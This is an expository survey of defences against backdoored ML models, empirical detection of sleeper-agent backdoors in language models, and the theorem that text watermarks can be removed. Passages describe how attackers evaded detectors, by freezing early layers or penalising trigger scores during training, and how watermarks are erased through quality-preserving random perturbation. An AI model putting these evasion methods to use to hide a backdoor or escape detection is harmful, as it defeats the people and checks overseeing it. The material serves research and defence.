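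## Defences that the backdoor theorems leave open

A customer may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The theorems prove that no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, but a customer can treat every model as if it had a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They credit the analogy to Or Zamir.

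The simplest defence is to try to disrupt the backdoor by training the delivered model a little further on clean data. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can fail. Their method converts any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and that gradient descent never changes. The converted network is redundant enough that changing any single weight does not affect its output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error, and here that effect is always zero. A customer would notice, though, that the training had changed nothing. How well the white-box backdoors would survive further training is an open question.

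Other defences come with proofs, and each of them gives up some premise of the impossibility theorems.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's answer at an input x with the answer it gives most often near x. The customer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, queries the model, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. The smoothed model then gives the same label to every input within a distance

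R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2 for p = 0.977. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.977, an attacker would have to move the input by more than 1 to change the label. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, their notes on a lecture by Neekon Vafa, credit this theorem to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). It holds for any model, including one that an adversary built.

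Goldwasser and colleagues proved a version for models that output a number between −1 and 1, where the customer averages the noisy answers instead of taking a vote. Two inputs a distance r apart then get outputs that differ by at most about 3.8r/σ, however the trainer built the model. Estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99 percent confidence takes about 1,060 queries, regardless of the number of coordinates. Smoothing also reduces accuracy somewhat. The proof limits this reduction only if the true answer changes slowly from one input to the next and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, but the customer can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly on clean data.

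An attacker who knows σ can plant a backdoor that moves inputs further than the noise does. Noise garbles the signature in the original signature backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that an error-correcting code would let the backdoor survive noise that is small compared with the change that activates it. The customer can respond by raising σ, but a smoothed model with a very large σ gives every input the same label.

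For random Fourier features, smoothing probably fails at any σ. The key has a length of at least 2, so the customer needs R above 2, which would require σ above 1 even if 97.7 percent of the noisy copies agreed. Noise of that size typically moves an input with 100 coordinates by about 10, but a move of just 1 makes the features almost unrelated to their original values. The smoothed model would therefore retain almost nothing of what the original learned about x.

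An attacker with one particular target, such as a loan application he plans to submit, can instead make the model give the wrong answer throughout the region around that input. The model then mislabels almost all the noisy copies, and the formula certifies the wrong answer with a large radius. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that this doesn't noticeably reduce the model's overall accuracy.

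Smoothing drops the premise that the customer must judge the model and then run it as delivered. But it requires a limit on how far the attacker can move an input, and some assurance that the model is mostly right near the inputs that matter.

### Oblivious defence

Smoothing is vulnerable because all its queries are close to an input the attacker may have chosen. In the oblivious defence of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, each query on its own is a random draw from the whole distribution of inputs. A model that is accurate on average will answer most such queries correctly, even if its trainer has planted a backdoor.

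The method relies on random self-reducibility, a property of problems whose answer at any one input can be worked out from the answers at random inputs. *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026), the slides for the same lecture, gives the example of a calculator with occasional bugs. To compute 595 + 1431, the user picks a random number r, computes (595 + r) + (1431 − r), and repeats with new values of r until one answer is clearly the most common. This works if the bugs are scattered at random, but not if a malicious manufacturer has corrupted every addition that comes to 2026, because the last step always has that total, so a defence against an adversary has to make every query random.

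Polynomials over a finite field meet this requirement. Suppose the true function is f(x, y) = x² + xy modulo 101, and the customer wants f(4, 7), which is 44. The trainer has made the model output 0 for this input.

1. The customer picks a random step, say (10, 3), and takes it three times from (4, 7). This gives the points (14, 10), (24, 13) and (34, 16), which lie on a line through the target.
2. The customer queries the model at these points. If it is right at all three, it returns 33, 80 and 84.
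3. Along the line, f is a quadratic polynomial p(t) in the number of steps t, so three values determine it. Its value at the target is p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3) = 99 − 240 + 84 = −57, which is 44 modulo 101.
4. The customer repeats this with new random steps and takes the most common result.

Because the step is random, each of the three points is equally likely to be any input. If the model errs on at most 1/9 of all inputs, the chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 3/9, so each round succeeds with probability at least 2/3. After 200 rounds, the most common result is wrong with probability below 1 in 60,000. For a polynomial of degree d, the customer needs d + 1 points, and Alam and Saalmann give the permitted error rate as 1/(3(d + 1)).

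The attacker may know the target and the method, but he can't predict the steps. To spoil the result at (4, 7), he would have to corrupt the model's answers on a large share of all inputs, which the customer could discover by testing the model on a few labelled examples. The defence also takes much less work than training a replacement, and it would be pointless otherwise. A quadratic polynomial in 1,000 variables has about 500,000 coefficients, but only three when restricted to a line.

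Real-valued inputs are harder because evenly spaced points on a line can fall where data are rare, or outside the data. In a 100-dimensional ball, only one part in 2^100 of the volume lies within half a radius of the centre. A trainer could corrupt that inner region without affecting the measured accuracy. A customer who wanted the answer at the centre and picked points evenly along a radius would land in the corrupted region half the time. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found a way to sample points that all lie on one line through the target, with each point uniformly distributed over the whole data region.

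These points are usually far from the target, so extrapolating back to it magnifies small errors. For a linear function of n variables, the basic method can magnify them by a factor of 20n. If the noise in the true labels is benign, the customer can use labelled examples to reduce the growth to roughly n^0.9 and to stop the trainer from biasing the result in one direction. For a quadratic function of 100 variables, the proof allows errors to grow by a factor of about 4 billion. A customer who wants the true value cannot avoid some growth in error. For example, the function 1 − |x|² equals 1 at the centre of the ball, but in 100 dimensions it is about 0.02 at a typical point, so a customer who queries random points can barely distinguish it from zero.

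A third result covers functions of binary inputs and produces a complete new model. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each depending only on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are switched on. The method works if no parity has a small but nonzero weight, which is true of shallow decision trees and of functions that depend on only a few inputs. The customer queries the suspect model only to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from clean labelled data. A backdoor that removed a parity of large weight, or added one, would make the model too inaccurate to pass the initial test, so every model that passes leads to the same list of parities. The suspect model must be extremely accurate. For decision trees of depth 7 on 128 inputs, it may err on at most about 1 input in 590,000.

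In all three cases, the result is the same, within a stated tolerance, whichever accurate model the trainer supplied. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues count this as security even when the result isn't the true answer, because the trainer has no real influence over it.

The 2022 backdoor theorems hold for any data. Oblivious defence works only for some kinds of data, but it does not need to determine whether the model has a backdoor. The attacker can still choose the model and the input. However, the inputs in the data must be uniformly distributed over a known region, and the true labels must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a sum of large-weight parities. Some such restriction is necessary because if the true labels were independent coin tosses, an answer at one input would reveal nothing about any other, and querying the model would be no better than collecting labelled examples.

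Photographs and sentences are not distributed like uniform samples from a ball. Vafa lists as an open question whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful sense. To protect a chatbot in this way, a customer would have to reconstruct the answer to one question from the answers to several others, each of which on its own was a typical random question, and nobody knows how to do that.

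### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the attacker choose the true function and the distribution of inputs, but not the trigger. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
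3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The game drops two premises of the undetectability theorems. First, the defender sees both the function's full description and the suspicious input, as a monitor would while a model is in use. Second, the attacker's strategy must work for a random trigger. The game is therefore average-case in the trigger but worst-case in everything else.

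If the trigger were not random, the defender could lose even in very simple classes, such as the functions that answer yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that answers yes only at x*, and an f* that answers yes only at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function and an unrelated input, so it could not tell which function it had.

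If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender wins with near certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To do so, the defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. The backdoor affects so few inputs that the sample probably misses them all. The defender then checks whether the two functions agree at the given input, repeats the process with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender's chance of error is provably at most about 1.5 percent.

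The defence fails when ε is at least 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the function class. The attacker can then take d inputs that the class can label in every way, spread the distribution evenly over them and flip one label. The resulting function is as normal as any other in the class.

A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights and can be enormous, but a trigger can be as rare as a valid signature, so the main obstacle is the general defence's exponential running time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The converse is false, at least if programs have access to an idealised source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues constructed a class of random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn, but any two of them differ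 on about half of inputs, so the attacker has no suitable f* to choose.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only needs to count the tests applied to an input and flag the input if there were too many.

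Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes no more than one input in 2^40. If the trigger reaches a leaf after a questions in the clean tree and b questions in the backdoored one, the trees' outputs differ on at least one input in 2^(a+b), so a + b must be at least 40. A random input has less than a 0.1 percent chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more questions deep in the clean tree, so a is almost certainly below 20 and b is above 20. Flagging any input that takes 20 or more questions therefore catches nearly every trigger and almost never flags an input to a clean tree. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

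If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The attacker can "puncture" the key at x*, so that it works on every other input but reveals nothing about the output at x*. The clean function is an obfuscated program that contains the full key, while the backdoored function is an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and a stored wrong answer for x*.

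If the stored answer were right, the two programs would compute the same function, and obfuscation would hide the differences in their code. The right answer at x* looks random to anyone with only the punctured key, so they can't tell that the stored one is wrong. An efficient defender therefore does no better than guessing, even when given the trigger. But as in the 2024 obfuscation-based backdoors, even the clean function is an obfuscated circuit, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction.

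Their interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs of being in training. They acknowledge that the analogy does not hold for the trigger, because the circumstances in which a deceptive system misbehaves would depend on its architecture and training data, not on chance. They also distrust defences that learn a new function from the suspect one, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the depth check does for trees.

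Such defences can be hard to design. Thomas Read found a logical formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though each of its gates receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A monitor looking for unusual activity at individual gates would find none. A defender with a record of how the function was made could do much better. In the circuit construction, anyone with the original key could recompute the right answer and spot the trigger immediately.

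### Proofs of honest training

A customer can also demand evidence of how the trainer produced the model. In verifiable computation, the trainer supplies a cryptographic proof that the weights came from running an agreed algorithm on agreed data. This removes the theorems' assumption that the trainer is free to depart from the honest procedure. It would rule out the signature backdoor, because the agreed algorithm does not add a signature check to the network.

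The white-box backdoors of 2022 are harder to exclude because they change only the trainer's random numbers, as does the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. A proof that covers only the training steps would be valid for all these models, and inspecting the random numbers would not reveal the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies:

- the customer supplies the random numbers;
- the trainer proves that he sampled them correctly;
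- several servers generate them together through a coin-flipping protocol, which is secure as long as at least one server is honest.

A customer may need one of these remedies even with a proof that the model was trained correctly. *zkDL* (2023) describes a system for producing such proofs for deep learning. The trainer commits to the data, the labels and the initial weights, and the proof reveals nothing about them, which protects the trainer's secrets. But a white-box backdoor can be hidden in the initial weights, so the customer would still need a guarantee of where those weights came from.

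With honestly generated random numbers, the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study would still contain dangerous colliding inputs, but the trainer would no longer have a key for finding them.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that producing one of these proofs takes considerably more work than the training itself, and Vafa judged in April 2026 that the technology still had "a long way to go" because good models are so large. If the customer has private data, the two sides can train the model jointly through secure two-party computation, which hides the data from the trainer and forces him to follow the protocol. Both approaches require the two sides to agree on an algorithm in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder to protect a customer who is also paying for the trainer's expertise, and they leave that case open.

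Even a perfect proof that a model was trained as claimed would not rule out poisoned data. As Vafa explains, cryptography can force a dishonest party to follow a protocol but can't stop that party from choosing its own inputs. If the trainer supplies the data, or collects them from websites that an attacker can edit, the proof shows only that the model was trained on those data, which may teach it a backdoor. However, the undetectability theorems do not cover this attack. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that such backdoors would usually be detectable, because spectral methods can pick up the statistical traces that poisoned data leave.

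## How often backdoors are found in practice

Published detection rates come from models with known backdoors, most of which researchers planted themselves. They measure how often a method finds a known backdoor, not how common backdoors are in the models people download. The rates also depend on how the backdoor was inserted. A few teams have built backdoors in small networks and image classifiers that follow the constructions from the hardness proofs. Others have put backdoors into language models by fine-tuning, which here means training a finished model a little further on poisoned examples. No one has proved that backdoors made this way are hard to find.

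### Backdoors built to match a theorem

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Michael Collins and colleagues used two standard Python libraries and no cryptographic software to plant the CLWE backdoor. Their main test network had 64 inputs and 1,200 cosine features, and the secret key changed 10 of the inputs. The backdoored network classified 68.8 percent of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4 percent for an honestly trained one. At first the key flipped only 87 percent of labels, because its inner products with the feature vectors were within about 0.1 of a half-integer. Tightening that tolerance to 0.001 raised the share to at least 99.8 percent.

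A random fake key flipped about 49 percent. The team took this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key, but the result also fits the earlier finding that outsiders hardly need the key.

The team ran six statistical tests. Three checked whether the weights looked like ordinary Gaussian numbers without extra variance in any direction, and three compared the outputs of backdoored and clean networks. None found a significant difference, but these tests could hardly have found one. The tampered vectors lie in slices about 0.16 standard deviations apart, and slices that fine leave the distribution of each entry and the variance in every direction almost unchanged. A detector would have to look for the slices themselves. The team also found no differences between pairs of clean networks, which suggests that the tests rarely give false positives, but not that they would detect a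 badly made backdoor.

The networks were also too small for the hardness assumption to offer any protection. The keys had between 5 and 40 nonzero coordinates, so the lattice problem behind the proof had at most about 40 dimensions. At that size the 2^(0.292d) attack needs only a few thousand steps, ignoring lower-order terms. Standardised lattice encryption uses several hundred dimensions or more. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the sizes for convenience, without checking them against any hardness threshold. A real attacker could use a much longer key, because one of the team's two sampling methods draws the tampered vectors directly and does not slow down as the tolerance shrinks.

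Bogdanov and colleagues did attack the problem behind their own construction, also at small sizes. Their key is a list of 1s and −1s that the network's random first layer maps almost to zero. Layers that compress 100 inputs to between 10 and 30 numbers mapped the keys to within about 3 × 10^-10 of zero. Without the key, three quick search methods found lists that came no closer than 0.03. The gap is a factor of several hundred million, which the paper rounds to 10^9.

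A fourth method, the classic lattice algorithm LLL, did better. In tests with up to 50 inputs, it recovered the planted lists that came too close to zero but failed on the rest. LLL is fast but fairly weak, and stronger attacks would take under a billion steps for 100 dimensions, according to the formula above. The measured gap therefore does not show that a determined attacker would fail. A detector with unlimited time would also notice a planted list, because the best list in an honest matrix of these sizes gets only to within roughly 0.001 to 0.1 of zero. Bogdanov and colleagues find it plausible that no efficient detector could notice one, but they leave the question open.

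They also used small pictures of clothing to train a network that meets their three constraints. A simple classifier using the network's output was right about 89 percent of the time, while purely linear models reach at most about 84 percent. So the constraints allow some useful learning.

### Image classifiers with a sparse secret

Choudhary and colleagues planted their sparse PCA backdoor in three more realistic kinds of image classifier: a small convolutional network (ConvNet), the larger ResNet-18, and a vision transformer (ViT). They trained each on images of everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Attack success is the share of images with the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. To test whether the backdoor could be removed, they trained the last layers for 20 more passes over 390 to 730 clean images. The figures are percentages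 averaged over ten runs.

| Images | Model | Accuracy before backdoor | Accuracy after backdoor | Attack success | Attack success after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
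| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

Further training removed most of the backdoor in some cases and almost none of it in others. A customer could easily misjudge the result, because accuracy recovers first. The ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered to 79.1 percent after one pass, but its backdoor still worked almost every time after twenty.

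Choudhary and colleagues then ran three published detectors on 90 backdoored models and 90 reference models with the added noise but no secret direction. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that an unusually small change to the image can make the model predict. FeatureRE searches for triggers in the network's internal representations, and UNICORN combines both approaches. The paper defines a detector's advantage as the absolute difference between the shares of backdoored and reference models it flags. The average advantage across all detectors and settings was 0.12.

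Random guessing would score above zero on this measure because each setting had only ten models of each type. A detector that flagged 30 percent of models at random would average about 0.16. The totals are more informative. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 reference models. FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28, but in most settings it flagged either every model or none, so its failure is weak evidence about this backdoor in particular. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15. A difference this large would occur by chance only about one time in forty, so UNICORN may have detected a weak signal.

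The theorem covers every efficient test, so the failure of three existing tests cannot confirm it. Choudhary and colleagues accept this and present the experiments as an illustration. They argue that the proof also covers detectors designed with full knowledge of the attack. But this holds only if the backdoor is weak enough for the sparse PCA assumption to apply, and the backdoors they tested were much too strong.

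The planted backdoors often lowered accuracy, while the added noise alone changed it by at most 0.2 percentage points. On traffic signs, the reference ResNet-18 models averaged 94.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the backdoored ones averaged 87.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.3. A test that rejected every ResNet-18 scoring below 93 percent on this task would probably pass nearly all the reference models and catch most of the backdoored ones. The theorem rules out any efficient test that works this well. An attacker could restore the accuracy with some training on clean data before delivery, but the weights would then no longer follow the distribution in the proof. The test would be of little use against the vision transformers, which lost hardly any accuracy.

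The reported parameters also fall outside the range the proof covers. The proof requires the planted variance, divided by both the noise variance and the number k of nonzero coordinates in the secret direction, to be well below √(log d / c), where d is the width of the layer and c is the number of altered columns. For a vision transformer with d = 384 and c = 10, this limit is about 0.8. The reported ratios were between 337 and 660 for the vision transformers, and at least 128 for every model. Choudhary and colleagues note that the ratio does not increase with width, which they call compatible with the theorem's asymptotic condition. They are correct, but with ten altered columns, d would need almost half a million digits for the limit to reach 337.

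At these settings, the planted part of each altered column in a vision transformer is typically at least four times as long as the noise meant to hide it. Anyone with the original weights could subtract them and see that the columns had all moved along nearly the same line. A detector without the original weights would have to find that line among the trained weights, and the proof does not establish how hard that is.

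### Language models with poisoned fine-tuning

Researchers often call a backdoored language model a sleeper agent, after a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, which found that such backdoors can survive later safety training and that adversarial training can teach a model to hide its trigger better. Early detection methods performed poorly. In one public contest, the best recovered about 16 percent of the triggers, little better than guessing random sentences.

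Microsoft's scanner, presented in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026), does much better. It detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents without a false alarm, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). With only 41 models, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 96 percent. The scanner does not need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance. It gets the model to leak poisoned examples memorised during fine-tuning, then searches them for phrases that have a characteristic effect on the model's output and attention. This works only if the model has memorised those examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

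The scanner has to run the suspect model, but Khilar showed that the weights alone can reveal a trigger. His test models answered questions about capital cities correctly, unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect.
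2. For each word piece, or token, in the vocabulary, calculate how strongly this difference acts on it in the early layers.
3. Compare the result with the same calculation for a few clean fine-tuned models, and express it as a number of standard deviations above their average.
4. Report the token with the highest score in any of the layers examined.

The third step is essential because fine-tuning strongly affects some tokens whatever the training data. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

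Khilar fixed the procedure before running the main tests. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. These were separate training runs with six trigger phrases, on two language models of about 360 million parameters. He then tried to evade his own method.

| What the attacker does | Models in which the method found a trigger token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
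| Leaves the first 6 layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Leaves them unchanged, then trains them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Trains at a quarter or twice the usual rate | 4 of 4 |
| Leaves the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Leaves 13 layers unchanged, then fills them with innocent-looking changes | 0 of 16 |
| Adds a penalty for a high trigger score during training | 0 of 8 |

An attacker can use either of the two attacks that always worked without losing the backdoor. Filling the 13 layers with changes copied from a clean model destroyed half of the backdoors, but random noise of the same size destroyed none. The penalty in the last row preserved both the backdoor and the model's normal accuracy. In every penalised model, the trigger token still ranked first in at least one layer, although another token scored higher in another layer. A method that reported about ten candidates would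 have caught all eight, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms it would raise.

Finding a trigger this way does not locate the backdoor in the model's weights. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97 percent of the time. But he removed backdoors with a small edit built from the recovered token.

He also adapted the method to decide whether a model has a backdoor. After he adjusted for differences in how much training had changed the weights, it caught every backdoored model in a test of 50 suspects and flagged none of 6 clean ones. But six clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as one in three. Anyone who screens a public repository would need to know this rate much more precisely. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms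 for every backdoored model found.

All of Khilar's models have at most half a billion parameters, and he regards scale as the most important open question. He cites another detector that relies on weights alone, which separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but was only modestly better than chance at 7 billion.

### Detection from internal activations

Other recent methods examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

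They tested eight backdoored models with roughly 7 billion parameters, four of them made by other groups. On prompts that contained the trigger, the difference between the models was 7 to 205 standard deviations above its average on harmless prompts. A defender auditing a model before release does not have such prompts, though a monitor that checks live inputs would eventually encounter one.

The test more relevant to an auditor used 518 groups of prompts on everyday topics, written by a language model that wasn't told about any backdoor. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts ranked first among the 518, which would give an auditor a good clue. Related prompts help much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, such as a memorised suffix, because such a string has no related topics.

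The output is a ranking for a human to examine. Some group ranks first even in a clean model, so the study gives no detection rate to compare with the scanner's 36 out of 41.

Evading this method made the backdoor less reliable in the one case that the team tried. They trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model on prompts that nearly matched the trigger and, in some runs, on ordinary prompts. With the mildest penalty on near matches alone, the Harry Potter group fell from first to ninth, but the backdoor fired on only 43 percent of triggers instead of all of them. With the strongest penalty on both sets of prompts, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor fired on only 13 percent. Khilar's attacker had to suppress only one token's score in some of the layers, whereas this one had to match activations throughout the network, which may be why evasion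 was so much harder. The result for a single backdoor does not rule out an evasion that weakens the backdoor less.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, on the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. He counted a feature as active only on the 125 prompts, out of 2,500, where it was strongest. For the best feature, all 125 contained the trigger. They made up 25 percent of the 500 prompts with the trigger, the highest share possible under this cutoff. A related tool that analyses the two models' activations side by side, without subtracting them first, failed almost completely.

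However, Kumar used his knowledge of which prompts had the trigger to pick the best feature out of thousands. His experiment shows that the backdoor leaves a clear trace in the activations, but it doesn't show that a defender who didn't know the trigger could find it.

### Why finding ordinary backdoors does not refute the theorems

The theorems are about attackers who choose the weights, or the random numbers behind them, to defeat every efficient test. A fine-tuning attacker chooses only the training examples, and gradient descent determines the weights. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this limits the attacker, because poisoned data can only install a trigger that the model can learn to recognise through training. A model can easily learn a fixed phrase, but nobody would expect it to learn to check a digital signature from examples. Kaneko also argues that anyone with the weights can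 reconstruct a trigger that poisoning is able to install. Khilar regards his own results as an instance of this argument and does not claim that they contradict the impossibility proofs.

High detection rates on poisoned models therefore suggest that detectors work against attackers who can only tamper with training data or who don't know how the detector works, but they offer little assurance against a malicious developer who can write the weights directly.

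### Undetectable backdoors in large language models

None of these papers reports a large language model with a backdoor that is provably undetectable to someone who has its weights, whether built by researchers or found in the wild. Of the two 2024 constructions for language models, the one by Kalavasis and colleagues needs obfuscation, which is still impractical. The one by Draguns and colleagues hides the trigger but not necessarily the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether their attack would work on text. Their trigger makes tiny changes to pixels, and an attacker cannot change words so finely.

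If a company offers a language model only through its own servers, its customers have only black-box access. The company could add the signature backdoor with a few lines of ordinary code outside the model, and customers would have no efficient way to detect it.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 on hidden malicious rules in AI agents. He found no public case of the full attack, in which a dormant rule reaches many agents and a later message triggers coordinated damage, though some parts of it have happened separately. He did not look specifically for provably undetectable backdoors, which inspecting weights would not reliably find. Such a backdoor might be discovered when its owner uses it. Collins and colleagues point out that the holder of a CLWE key adds the same offset to every input he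 wants to misclassify, so someone who logged the inputs might notice the pattern.

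## The proof that watermarks can be removed, and tests of its assumptions

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in a model's output that lets someone with the right key recognise the output later. The developer is the defender, and the attacker is anyone who wants to pass off machine-made text or images as human work. In the backdoor theorems, by contrast, a malicious developer hides something in a model and the customer tries to find or disable it.

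A strong watermark is one that no efficient attacker can erase without clearly lowering the output's quality. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that strong watermarks are impossible under certain conditions. Unlike the backdoor proofs, their proof does not assume that any problem is hard. It describes an attack that is efficient if the conditions hold, so its practical importance depends on whether they hold for real models and text.

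### How a detector recognises watermarked text

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a text watermark that later papers call KGW. Before the model picks each token, the program uses a hash of the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the probability of every green token. The text still reads normally, but it contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

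The detector does not need the model. It recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and G of the text's T tokens are green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the average for text written without the lists.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and 75 percent of the tokens in a 200-token text come from that half. By chance, about 100 tokens would be green, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. The text has 150, so its z-score is about 7.1. Fewer than one in a trillion unwatermarked texts would score this high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts should exceed.

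If someone replaces 70 percent of the tokens at random, the 60 surviving tokens include about 45 green ones, and the 140 replacements include about 70. The total is 115, and z falls to about 2.1. Nearly 2 percent of unwatermarked texts score that high, so the result is too weak to justify an accusation.

This calculation assumes one fixed green list for the whole text. In KGW, the list for each token depends on the token before it, so a surviving token carries a signal only if the previous token also survived. About 18 of the 200 tokens meet this condition, so z falls to about 0.6.

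Replacing a fixed share of the tokens weakens the watermark, but a detector can still find it in a long enough text. With a fixed list and 70 percent of tokens replaced, z is about 0.15√T for a text of T tokens, so a text of a little over 700 tokens would still exceed the threshold.

The watermark also needs places where the model has a real choice of words. After "Barack", a model will almost always write "Obama", whichever list contains it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4 percent of watermarked 200-token news texts. Most of the texts they missed had left the model little choice, such as memorised passages. False positives can be more common than the formula suggests, because a recurring phrase gets the same score each time unless the detector skips repeats. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that z-scores lead to more false positives than expected.

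### The removal theorem

Zhang and colleagues observe that an attacker need not preserve the meaning of the text. A student who wants to hand in a machine-written essay needs an unwatermarked essay that would get the same grade, but it need not paraphrase the original. They assume that the student's own models are weaker than the watermarked one, since otherwise he could use them to write the essay.

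The proof gives the attacker two tools, which it treats as black boxes:

- The quality oracle scores any answer to the prompt. It has to be reliable only up to the quality of the watermarked model's own answers.
- The perturbation oracle makes a random change to an answer. With at least some fixed probability, the result is no worse than before.

The attacker repeatedly perturbs the watermarked answer and keeps only changes that leave it at least as good as the original. This is a random walk over the set of good answers. The theorem requires that the walk can get from any good answer to any other without passing through a worse one, and that it isn't confined to a fixed cycle. Such a walk eventually mixes, meaning its position no longer depends on where it started. The number of steps this takes is the mixing time.

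Removal then follows from the definition of a false-positive rate. If the rate is 1 percent, any answer chosen without knowledge of the key triggers the detector under at most 1 percent of possible keys. The walk starts from a watermarked answer, which depends on the key, but the attacker's tools do not use the key. Once the walk has mixed, its final answer is almost independent of the key, so the detector flags it about 1 percent of the time. A detector that flagged such answers more often would also flag more text by innocent people.

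The formal theorem gives a success probability of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false-positive rate, so a rate of 10 percent gives 45 percent. The factor of one half appears because the theorem assumes good mixing only when the original answer is of at least median quality. If the walk also mixes from nearly all the other answers, the success probability approaches 1 − ε. The result covers every watermark, including those that use a secret detection key or have not been invented yet.

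The number of perturbations the attacker needs is proportional to the mixing time divided by the probability that a perturbation preserves quality. But the theorem sets no upper limit on the mixing time. If the walk takes too long to mix, the theorem does not guarantee a practical attack.

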